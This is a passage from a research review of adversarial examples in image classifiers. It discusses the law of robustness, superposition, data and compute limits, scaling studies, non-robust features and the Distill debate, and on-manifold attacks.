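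Even where the law applies, it only partly explains adversarial examples. L is the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average slope is exponentially small. The law therefore implies that a small model is fragile somewhere, but it doesn't explain why models are fragile near almost every picture. A large model can also satisfy the bound and still be fragile.

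They showed that three-layer networks can violate the law if their weights are large enough. Their proof of the law left open the case of two-layer networks with arbitrarily large weights, which *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up.

### Features packed into too few neurons

Another capacity explanation is superposition, in which a layer of a network stores more features than it has neurons. Networks appear to represent features, such as fur or wheels, as directions in the space of a layer's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than m features by letting their directions overlap a little.

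Each active feature then slightly changes the network's reading of the features it overlaps with. This interference is small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together. If 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each one by 0.02 raises the target's reading by 0.8.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that a small artificial network's vulnerability to adversarial examples closely followed the number of features it stored per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories could explain them without it.

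Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reversed the packing, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust ones.

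Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activations into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

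This evidence is weaker than that from the toy experiments. Adversarial training may make a network ignore fine detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct regardless of how it stored its features. The rise in active features could also be a side effect of pushing the network into unfamiliar states, and a one-step attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a full-sized network and test whether its robustness changed as a result.

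Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They trained small linear networks to represent many classes in a narrow layer, then calculated the best attack from how the classes overlapped there. The attacks that PGD found closely matched the calculated one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement is partly built in, because the best attack on a linear network is its gradient, which PGD follows.

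Their results on transfer are more informative. As separately trained networks came to arrange their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred from one to another rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data determined how the features were arranged, which would explain why networks trained on similar pictures share adversarial examples. The researchers also added narrow layers to vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and attacks on these models had the structure the researchers had predicted.

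### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

A network with enough capacity might still lack the data to become robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. Each input has d values, with averages θ₁, …, θ_d in one class and −θ₁, …, −θ_d in the other. For example, each average could be +1 or −1, with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 × d^(1/4) added to each value.

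Suppose a learner sees one example, x, from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input from the same class, the averages contribute 1 each to the score, for a total of d. The noise in the two examples contributes about σ²√d, or 0.25d. The signal is nearly four times the noise, so one example is enough for an ordinary error rate well below 1%.

As with any linear classifier, an l-infinity attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 0.8σ, so the reduction is about 0.8 × ε × σ × d. This is larger than the signal when ε is more than about 1.25/σ, a threshold that falls as the dimension rises. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of √n, and the attack fails once n exceeds roughly:

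0.64 × ε² × σ² = 0.16 × ε² × √d

For ε = 0.5, the table gives the results of a fuller calculation that also includes the signal in the weights and the noise in the new input.

| Input dimension | Noise (σ) | Robust error after one example | Examples needed for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.6 | about 70% | 5 |
| 3,072 | 3.7 | 98% | 7 |
| 150,528 | 9.8 | almost 100% | 27 |

A cleverer method can't do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly 50% or more on average. With so few examples, the best estimate of each θ is small enough for an attacker to subtract it from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. The training data then provides no way to tell the altered inputs of the two classes apart, so a classifier can only guess.

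This attack changes every input of a class in the same way and works against every learning algorithm, so it would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the attack moves the averages of the two classes, which is an ordinary distribution shift in an unlucky direction. As in the joint argument, a small shift in many dimensions is enough to cause errors. But here the training data vary in every direction, and the errors arise because there are too few examples to measure the averages precisely.

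How much more training data robust accuracy needs than ordinary accuracy depends on the distribution. When every value is exactly +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's first task, one example can be enough for both, provided the classifier rounds its inputs. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many values.

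Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three image datasets and consistently found that the networks needed more examples to improve robust accuracy than ordinary accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Their CIFAR-10 result helps distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of capacity. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, while its ordinary accuracy on new pictures was about 87%. The network had enough capacity to be robust on the pictures it had seen, but that robustness often failed to carry over to new ones.

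The additional pictures don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. Training a network to keep its predictions stable on unlabelled pictures improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

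Some results appear to contradict the data explanation. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can reduce adversarially trained models' accuracy on unaltered inputs, although a model could lose this accuracy while becoming more robust. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that more data can widen the generalization gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models.

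### Enough data, but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that data are the main obstacle. They prove that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a learner can find one about as good from a number of examples proportional to log N. The learner measures the robust error of every candidate on the training data and keeps the best. For a task like Schmidt and colleagues', with about 2^d possible sets of averages, this takes on the order of d examples, but trying 2^d candidates is impossible for any realistic d.

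They then constructed a task that no efficient method seems able to learn robustly. A simple linear classifier can learn it non-robustly, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn it robustly. The robust pattern is hidden in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space, and its simpler statistics match those of plain noise. They proved that any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data would need an exponential number of queries to find the pattern. Most standard training methods learn this way, including the gradient descent used for neural networks.

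The proof shows that computation can be the obstacle, but it uses a task designed to be hard. It doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, although Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn expect them to fail as well. Human vision suggests that recognising ordinary objects robustly doesn't require an exponential search, at least for a system that evolution has already prepared. For artificial networks, the practical question is how fast robustness improves as researchers spend more on training.

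### How far scale has helped

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured this on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted the results with a formula in which the loss, a measure of error, has three parts:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

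N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pictures. A, B, α and β are positive constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

If either capacity or data were the only shortage, the best use of a larger budget would be to increase that one. With realistic training images, it was best to increase both at similar rates. With poor images, it was better to put more of the budget into parameters, because extra poor images added little. The best network led RobustBench with about 74% robust accuracy, 3 percentage points above the previous record.

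This also shows a limit of the universal law, which applies only to models that memorise noise in their training data. The networks in the scaling experiments saw almost every picture only once. More data can therefore make robustness easier to achieve, even though it raises the number of parameters the law requires. For 100 million pictures, the law would require 1.5 billion parameters for a smooth fit even with an effective dimension of 15, nearly five times as many as the largest network in the experiments had.

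Robustness improves slowly with more computation. The network that reached 74% robust accuracy took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their fitted curve levels off at about 90%. These estimates extrapolate to a billion times the computation of the largest training run, and a better training method would change the curve.

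The 90% limit may reflect the test more than the networks. In a small study, people looked at the pictures that had fooled the best network. From their answers, the researchers estimate that people would also score only about 90% on attacked pictures, because about 10% of those pictures no longer fit their original labels. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. If that estimate is right, only about 16 of the network's 26 percentage points of robust error are real mistakes.

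Robust accuracy has more room to improve on harder images. In Bunzel's comparison, average robust accuracy was lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks on ImageNet used perturbations only half as large.

All these gains came from networks with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks with ordinary training also resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the attacks changed the input only slightly. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found a similar improvement against gradient-based attacks, but the improvement disappeared under a stronger attack that searches for the smallest successful change. The larger networks had smaller gradients, which made the first kind of attack less effective without making the networks robust.

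More recent experiments are also ambiguous. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that models with more complex learned functions were more robust to most gradient-based attacks. But models with simpler functions sometimes did better against an attack that uses only the model's output scores. None of these experiments shows that size alone makes a network robust to strong attacks.

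## Are adversarial perturbations real patterns in the training data?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network's response to an adversarial perturbation is often correct given the training data. Some patterns predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them. An attacker can then fool the network by adding a faint pattern that predicts another class. Under most of the explanations so far, the response is instead a fault, left over from initialization or caused by a shortage of capacity or data.

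### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training distribution. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

- Useful: the average of y × f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0.
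- Robustly useful: the average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is at least γ, for some γ > 0.
- Useful but non-robust: the feature meets the first condition, but under attack the average falls below 0.

The simplest kind of feature measures how far an input lies along one direction. Let s be the standard deviation of the data in that direction. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 means dividing by s, so an attacker with an l2 limit of ε can lower y × f(x) by ε/s:

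usefulness under attack = ρ − ε/s

If ρ and ε are both 0.5, a feature with s = 2 keeps a usefulness of 0.25, while one with s = 0.1 falls to −4.5. So a non-robust feature of this kind is a direction in which natural pictures vary only slightly, but in a way that depends on their class. The leftover weights in the joint argument are different because they multiply inputs that never vary and so can't predict anything.

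Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds of useful feature, because both reduce the error on the training data.

### Training on robust features only

The first experiment tested whether changing only the training data could make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, say of a cat, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the cat. They labelled the result "cat". Any pattern that the robust network ignores still comes from the random picture, so it should not help predict the label.

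They then trained a new network on these rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
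| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the right pictures therefore gave some robustness. The control pictures still look like the random ones they started from, so a person would say that most of their labels are wrong. Yet the network trained on them labelled 87.7% of normal pictures correctly.

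Later studies found that networks like the one in the third row are less robust than that row suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that one such network kept only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, far above an ordinary network's 3.7%. At 8/255, the retested network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

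Crawford and colleagues suggest that the rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features. When they used the new network to rebuild pictures a second time, the results looked like the random starting pictures, as in the control. So the experiment shows that the data affect robustness, but not how robust a network would be if someone removed every non-robust feature from its training data.

### Training on the wrong labels

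The second experiment is a more direct test of whether perturbations contain useful patterns:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for a training picture, and perturb the picture within an l2 limit of 0.5 until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the perturbed picture with the target class, and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures alone.
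5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose each picture's target class at random from all the classes, so a few pictures kept their own label. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and dogs were labeled "frog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

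| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that learned only from the visible content would call nearly every real cat a deer. Instead, the new CIFAR-10 network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label on the list only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, the result reversed, with the true label given 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5% of the time.

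Leftover weights alone can't produce this result. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 20 data coordinates and 3,052 unused ones, an attacker could change only the unused coordinates and swap the two labels. A new classifier trained on these altered inputs could learn the swapped labels from both groups of coordinates. But the unused coordinates are 0 in every unaltered test input, so only the data coordinates would affect its predictions, and it would get every test input wrong.

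### Two other readings of the result

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019 as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two of the comments offer other explanations for the second network's accuracy.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack, but afterwards it averages +0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in pictures labelled "dog". A network can learn from that difference. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5% test accuracy with the random targets, so leakage could explain a substantial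 part of the 63.3%. With the next-class targets he got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a network's labels pass on what it has learned, whether or not the pictures are perturbed. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures and wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those labelled pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly.

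Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A network can pass on only the features it uses, and if those features were useless on natural pictures, the second network would be inaccurate too. The reply is persuasive about usefulness, but the clothing experiment shows that a network can learn a useful rule from inputs that don't come from the natural distribution. The relabelling experiment is therefore good evidence that the first network's sensitivity to perturbations helps it classify natural pictures, but weaker evidence that the perturbations themselves resemble anything in those pictures.

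In his smallest example, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, although the labels followed no real pattern. The adversarial examples seem to have shown roughly where the first network's decision boundary lay. The dimpled-manifold model can explain the relabelling experiment in the same way. However, Wallace tested the second network on points the first had memorised, while Ilyas and colleagues tested on new pictures.

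### Shared features and transfer

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern predicts the label throughout the training distribution, two networks trained on different samples from that distribution will probably both learn it, and a perturbation that reverses the pattern will then fool both.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures, whose perturbations they had computed for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures, measured by accuracy on normal test pictures, were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The explanation predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and resembling the ResNet-50 in some other respect might also raise both a design's accuracy and how often it is fooled.

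*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives a similar interpretation of universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many pictures. Perturbations could also transfer between networks for other reasons. For example, the networks may pack features into overlapping directions in the same way, as the superposition explanation proposes.

Li and colleagues found that the training task matters more for transfer than the network's design. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three designs trained on labelled pictures. They transferred poorly between two networks of the same design when one had learned from labels and the other by contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture without using labels. This suggests that adversarial examples transfer well only when the training tasks also lead the networks to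 learn the same faint patterns from the shared data.

### Adversarial examples that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that other adversarial examples contain nothing a second network can use. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design. At each step of the attack, he changed the image to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten networks' predictions on the correct class. This should cancel any pattern the networks share. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations.

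| Attack | Success on the original network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

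His attack fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on the attack's outputs learned the visible content and predicted the shifted labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a test accuracy of 11.3% with random targets, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks, and 7.8% with next-class targets, compared with 33.4%.

Nakkiran concluded that ordinary attacks find features, but that bugs are abundant too. The table also complicates the original result, because even with the ordinary l-infinity attack, the second network predicted the shifted label more often than the true one. Networks therefore don't always rely more on non-robust features than on visible content.

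He also constructed a data set without any non-robust features in the ordinary sense. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can resist l-infinity attacks of up to 0.9. But when he trained a deep network until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise pictures.

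His last objection was that the definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a second that has the same value on every natural picture but reverses on unnatural pictures very close to them. The second feature is equally useful but non-robust. Every data set, including the black and white squares, therefore has non-robust features by this definition. Goh (2019) made a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. The sum is useful and fragile, although its fragile part predicts nothing.

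Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such cases, but replied that they can't explain the result of the next-class experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part of Goh's combined feature. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the new labels would learn to misclassify real pictures.

They also said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data set is their only cause. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of a network's vulnerability, so fixing every bug in the network would still leave it open to attack. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict this, but they do rule out the stronger reading that the paper's title suggests.

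### How many attacks use them?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and compared the average output of four similar networks before and after the perturbation. If that average changed by less than a tenth of its usual difference between natural pictures of the two classes, we can count the attack as a bug.

| Perturbation size (l-infinity) | Accuracy of the ordinary network under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
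|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, almost all successful attacks changed something that the other networks also use. But the ordinary network's accuracy had already fallen to 3.7% at 3/255, where two-fifths of the attacks were bugs. The attacks kept changing the input up to the limit after they had succeeded, so the last row may reflect these extra changes rather than the ones needed to cause the error.

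Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method to make attacks that don't transfer to other networks, and found that these attacks were fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked pictures, the network returned to the true label about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks still fooled the network about 95% of the time after the same changes.

This measure depends on the assumption that any perturbation affecting several networks involves a real feature of the data. The relabelling results support that assumption, but the measure can't test it independently.

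Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, not only training with labels. To test this, they used the first experiment's method to rebuild pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With labelled training, the non-robust pictures gave 65% of the accuracy of natural pictures, and the robust pictures gave 88%. With contrastive learning, the non-robust pictures gave 7% and the robust pictures 78%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

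The test's design favours that conclusion. A non-robust picture labelled "cat" may look like a truck and contain only a faint pattern typical of cats. Training without labels does nothing to favour that pattern over the visible truck. The result shows that non-robust features are less general than visible ones, but they can still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires.

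Some evidence also comes from images other than everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are widespread in medical images.

### Is this a rival to the shift explanation?

The relabelling experiments count against the joint argument's third premise, that attacks move inputs in directions the training data never constrain. If a perturbation adds a pattern that predicts "dog" in the training data, then the data did constrain the network's response to that pattern. In that case, the network gets the attacked picture wrong by applying a rule that worked on natural pictures.

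Even if adversarial perturbations are real patterns in the training data, attacked inputs still come from a different distribution. For a non-robust feature, y × f averages more than 0 on natural pictures and less than 0 on attacked ones, and a single distribution can't have both averages. In natural pictures, the shape of a cat usually occurs with the faint pattern of a cat, but an attack combines it with the faint pattern of a dog. The shape and the pattern may each be common, but the combination is rare, and this change in which features occur together is a distribution shift.

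Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks made this connection in their comment for *Distill*, calling the account a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted: models fail under shift because they rely on superficial correlations. In their view, adversarial examples are what one finds by looking for the worst possible shift.

Their main evidence came from networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks chose the right label out of 1,000 about half the time. Natural photographs therefore contain useful patterns that people can't see, and researchers can demonstrate them without any attack. This fills a gap in the relabelling experiment, where all the evidence depends on perturbations that a network helped to make.

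Gilmer and Hendrycks also warned that adversarial training may replace one set of superficial patterns with another. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine-grained changes but more sensitive to broad, smooth ones. In one test, it reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the filtering result and agreed that robustness should cover more than tiny perturbations. They disagreed about how new their own account was, arguing that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would remove. They had the same reservation about the work of Ford and colleagues, who trace adversarial errors and errors on noisy pictures to a common cause. Such an account still has to explain why networks are sensitive to noise, and reliance on faint patterns would be one reason.

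Superficial correlations alone don't explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them relies on a superficial correlation, but an attacker would have to replace the grass to fool it. A tiny change is enough only if the pattern is faint, or if it alters many weak patterns at once, as in Nakkiran's task for linear classifiers. High-dimensional inputs can make this easier because they have room for more weak patterns.

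Non-robust features may also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures that robust networks classify more accurately than ordinary ones do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks. If that is right, faint patterns sometimes point to the wrong class in natural pictures too, and attacks make this kind of mistake far more common.

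## Do adversarial examples survive when the shift is removed or trained for?

If adversarial examples require a distribution shift, an attacker limited to the training distribution should find few errors near correctly classified inputs. If the shift is also the main cause, training a network on the shifted inputs should remove most of the errors.

The first test is hard to run on photographs, because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs still belong to the distribution of natural ones. Different lenses leave different flaws and file compression adds more, so faint pixel noise might or might not count as natural. Researchers have avoided this problem by generating the pictures themselves.

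### Moving the camera

Madan and colleagues rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional models in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera in each scene, including its position, direction and field of view, and 11 more describe each light. The researchers drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges, so they knew exactly which pictures the training distribution could contain.

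The search starts from a picture that the network labels correctly. In each round it renders a batch of pictures with slightly different camera settings, picks those where the network's confidence in the correct label is lowest, and centres the next batch on those settings. It stops at the first wrong label or after 15 rounds. A second version changes the lights instead of the camera. Neither version adds noise to the pixels.

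| Network | Accuracy on random new pictures | Camera search finds an error | Lighting search finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, a ViT that needs less data | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
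| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |

Each success rate is an average over ten samples of 20 pictures that the network had labelled correctly. The successful camera changes averaged only 1.2% to 2.3% of the range of positions. Madan and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on explanations based on a difference between training and test distributions. The results refute the claim that every error near a correctly labelled picture requires a distribution shift.

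But these errors may be a different phenomenon from the panda example. The networks were wrong on 18% to 42% of random pictures before anyone searched for errors, and a search that tries many neighbouring pictures will often hit an ordinary mistake. If a search tried 10 pictures in each of 15 rounds, and each had a 1% chance of being misclassified, it would succeed 78% of the time. The table fits this reading, since the camera search succeeded most often against the least accurate networks. A small change of camera position can also change the picture a lot, because it moves every edge and can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255.

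Madan and colleagues also ran the search on artificial data, where the networks were more than 99% accurate. Each of the two classes filled its own box in a high-dimensional space, with a gap between the boxes. The search still found errors inside the boxes, clustered in the part of a box nearest the other class. A random draw would hardly ever land there, because many of its values would have to be extreme at once.

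With 20 dimensions and 100,000 training points, some networks were robust to the search and others weren't. To find out why, the researchers retrained one robust network, changing one random factor at a time. With new training points, the search succeeded on only 8% of inputs, but with new starting weights it succeeded on 99%. This is further evidence that training can leave weaknesses from initialization in place, in this case on inputs within the range of the training data.

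Training on the errors didn't help in a harder, 100-dimensional version of the task. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points, and the search still found new ones every time. They had expected this, because the errors came from within the training distribution, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger.

### Staying on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared attacks inside the distribution with ordinary pixel attacks on the same network, which the camera experiment doesn't do. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random changes of position, size, slant and rotation, so they knew the manifold of these pictures exactly. For handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, they had to approximate the manifold with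 a generative network.

They first attacked the pixels in the usual way, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, and then found the point on the manifold closest to each attacked letter. That point was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. But most random perturbations would do the same, so the result doesn't show that networks are especially sensitive in the directions that lead off the manifold.

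Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attacker to the settings that generate the pictures. Adversarial examples still existed, but they were significantly harder to find, and they changed the pictures in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. More training data reduced both ordinary test error and vulnerability to these attacks, but it had little effect on robustness to pixel attacks. If ordinary errors and errors under pixel attacks had the same cause, we would expect more data to reduce both.

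Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, repeated the comparison with a much more accurate network. Each picture shows a single curve on a 60 by 60 grid, and the network must detect whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 random numbers and computes its true label, so the researchers could generate as many correctly labelled pictures as they wanted. They trained the network on 66 million pictures, using each one only once.

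| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.75% |
| Attack on the numbers that generate the curve, at its most effective size | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, l2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% |

An attacker who stayed on the manifold lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while one who could change the pixels lowered it by about 86. A tight limit on the size of the changes doesn't explain the on-manifold attack's small effect. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and recomputed the true label after every attack. Larger changes did less damage than medium ones because they often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify.

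The two attacks also produced different kinds of mistake. The researchers estimated how far the numbers that generate each picture would have to move before its true label changed. The smallest move they tried could change the label of more than half of the pictures the network got wrong in ordinary testing, compared with 6% of all pictures. The on-manifold attack's errors were also closer to a label change than typical pictures were. In many of these pictures, two parts of the curve almost touch, and a person might hesitate too. The pixel attack worked on both easy and hard pictures, so its errors are much more like the panda example.

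These results seem to conflict with the camera experiment, where the search succeeded more than half the time against most networks. The main reason is probably a difference in accuracy, since on-manifold errors become rarer as test error falls. The network for curves was wrong on about 1% of random pictures, while the best network in the camera experiment was wrong on 18%. The search method may also matter. Madan and colleagues found that gradient-based searches struggled when only a few scene settings could change. Both on-manifold attacks used gradients, so they may have missed some errors, though a gradient-based search has many more directions to try with 1,200 numbers than with ten.

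Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres showed that a model with low test error can still make errors near the data. Kindermans and Staats object that people can't see points on a 500-dimensional sphere, so nobody can call a change to them imperceptible. The spheres are therefore a poor model of adversarial images such as the panda, but they remain a counterexample to any general claim that errors near the data must lie outside the distribution.

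### Pictures far from the training data

The shift explanation also predicts that networks should be easier to attack on inputs further from the training data. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) tested this on networks adversarially trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Test points far enough from the training data were still vulnerable to attack.

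The paper's "blind-spot" attack creates such points on purpose. It rescales a picture's pixel values and shifts them all by a constant, which moves the picture away from the training data but leaves it easy to recognize. It then adds an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The attack succeeded at high rates on both data sets.

This supports the idea that adversarial training protects mainly the region around the training points, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument about balls and tubes suggests. If the rescaling reduces the contrast between the ink and the background, a perturbation of the same size is larger relative to the digit, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. A shortage of training data could also explain the result, because a larger data set would leave fewer test points far from any training point.

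### From errors in noise to the decision boundary

To train a network for a shift, researchers have to choose a particular shifted distribution. Ford and colleagues chose random noise and showed how to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example from the error rate in noise.

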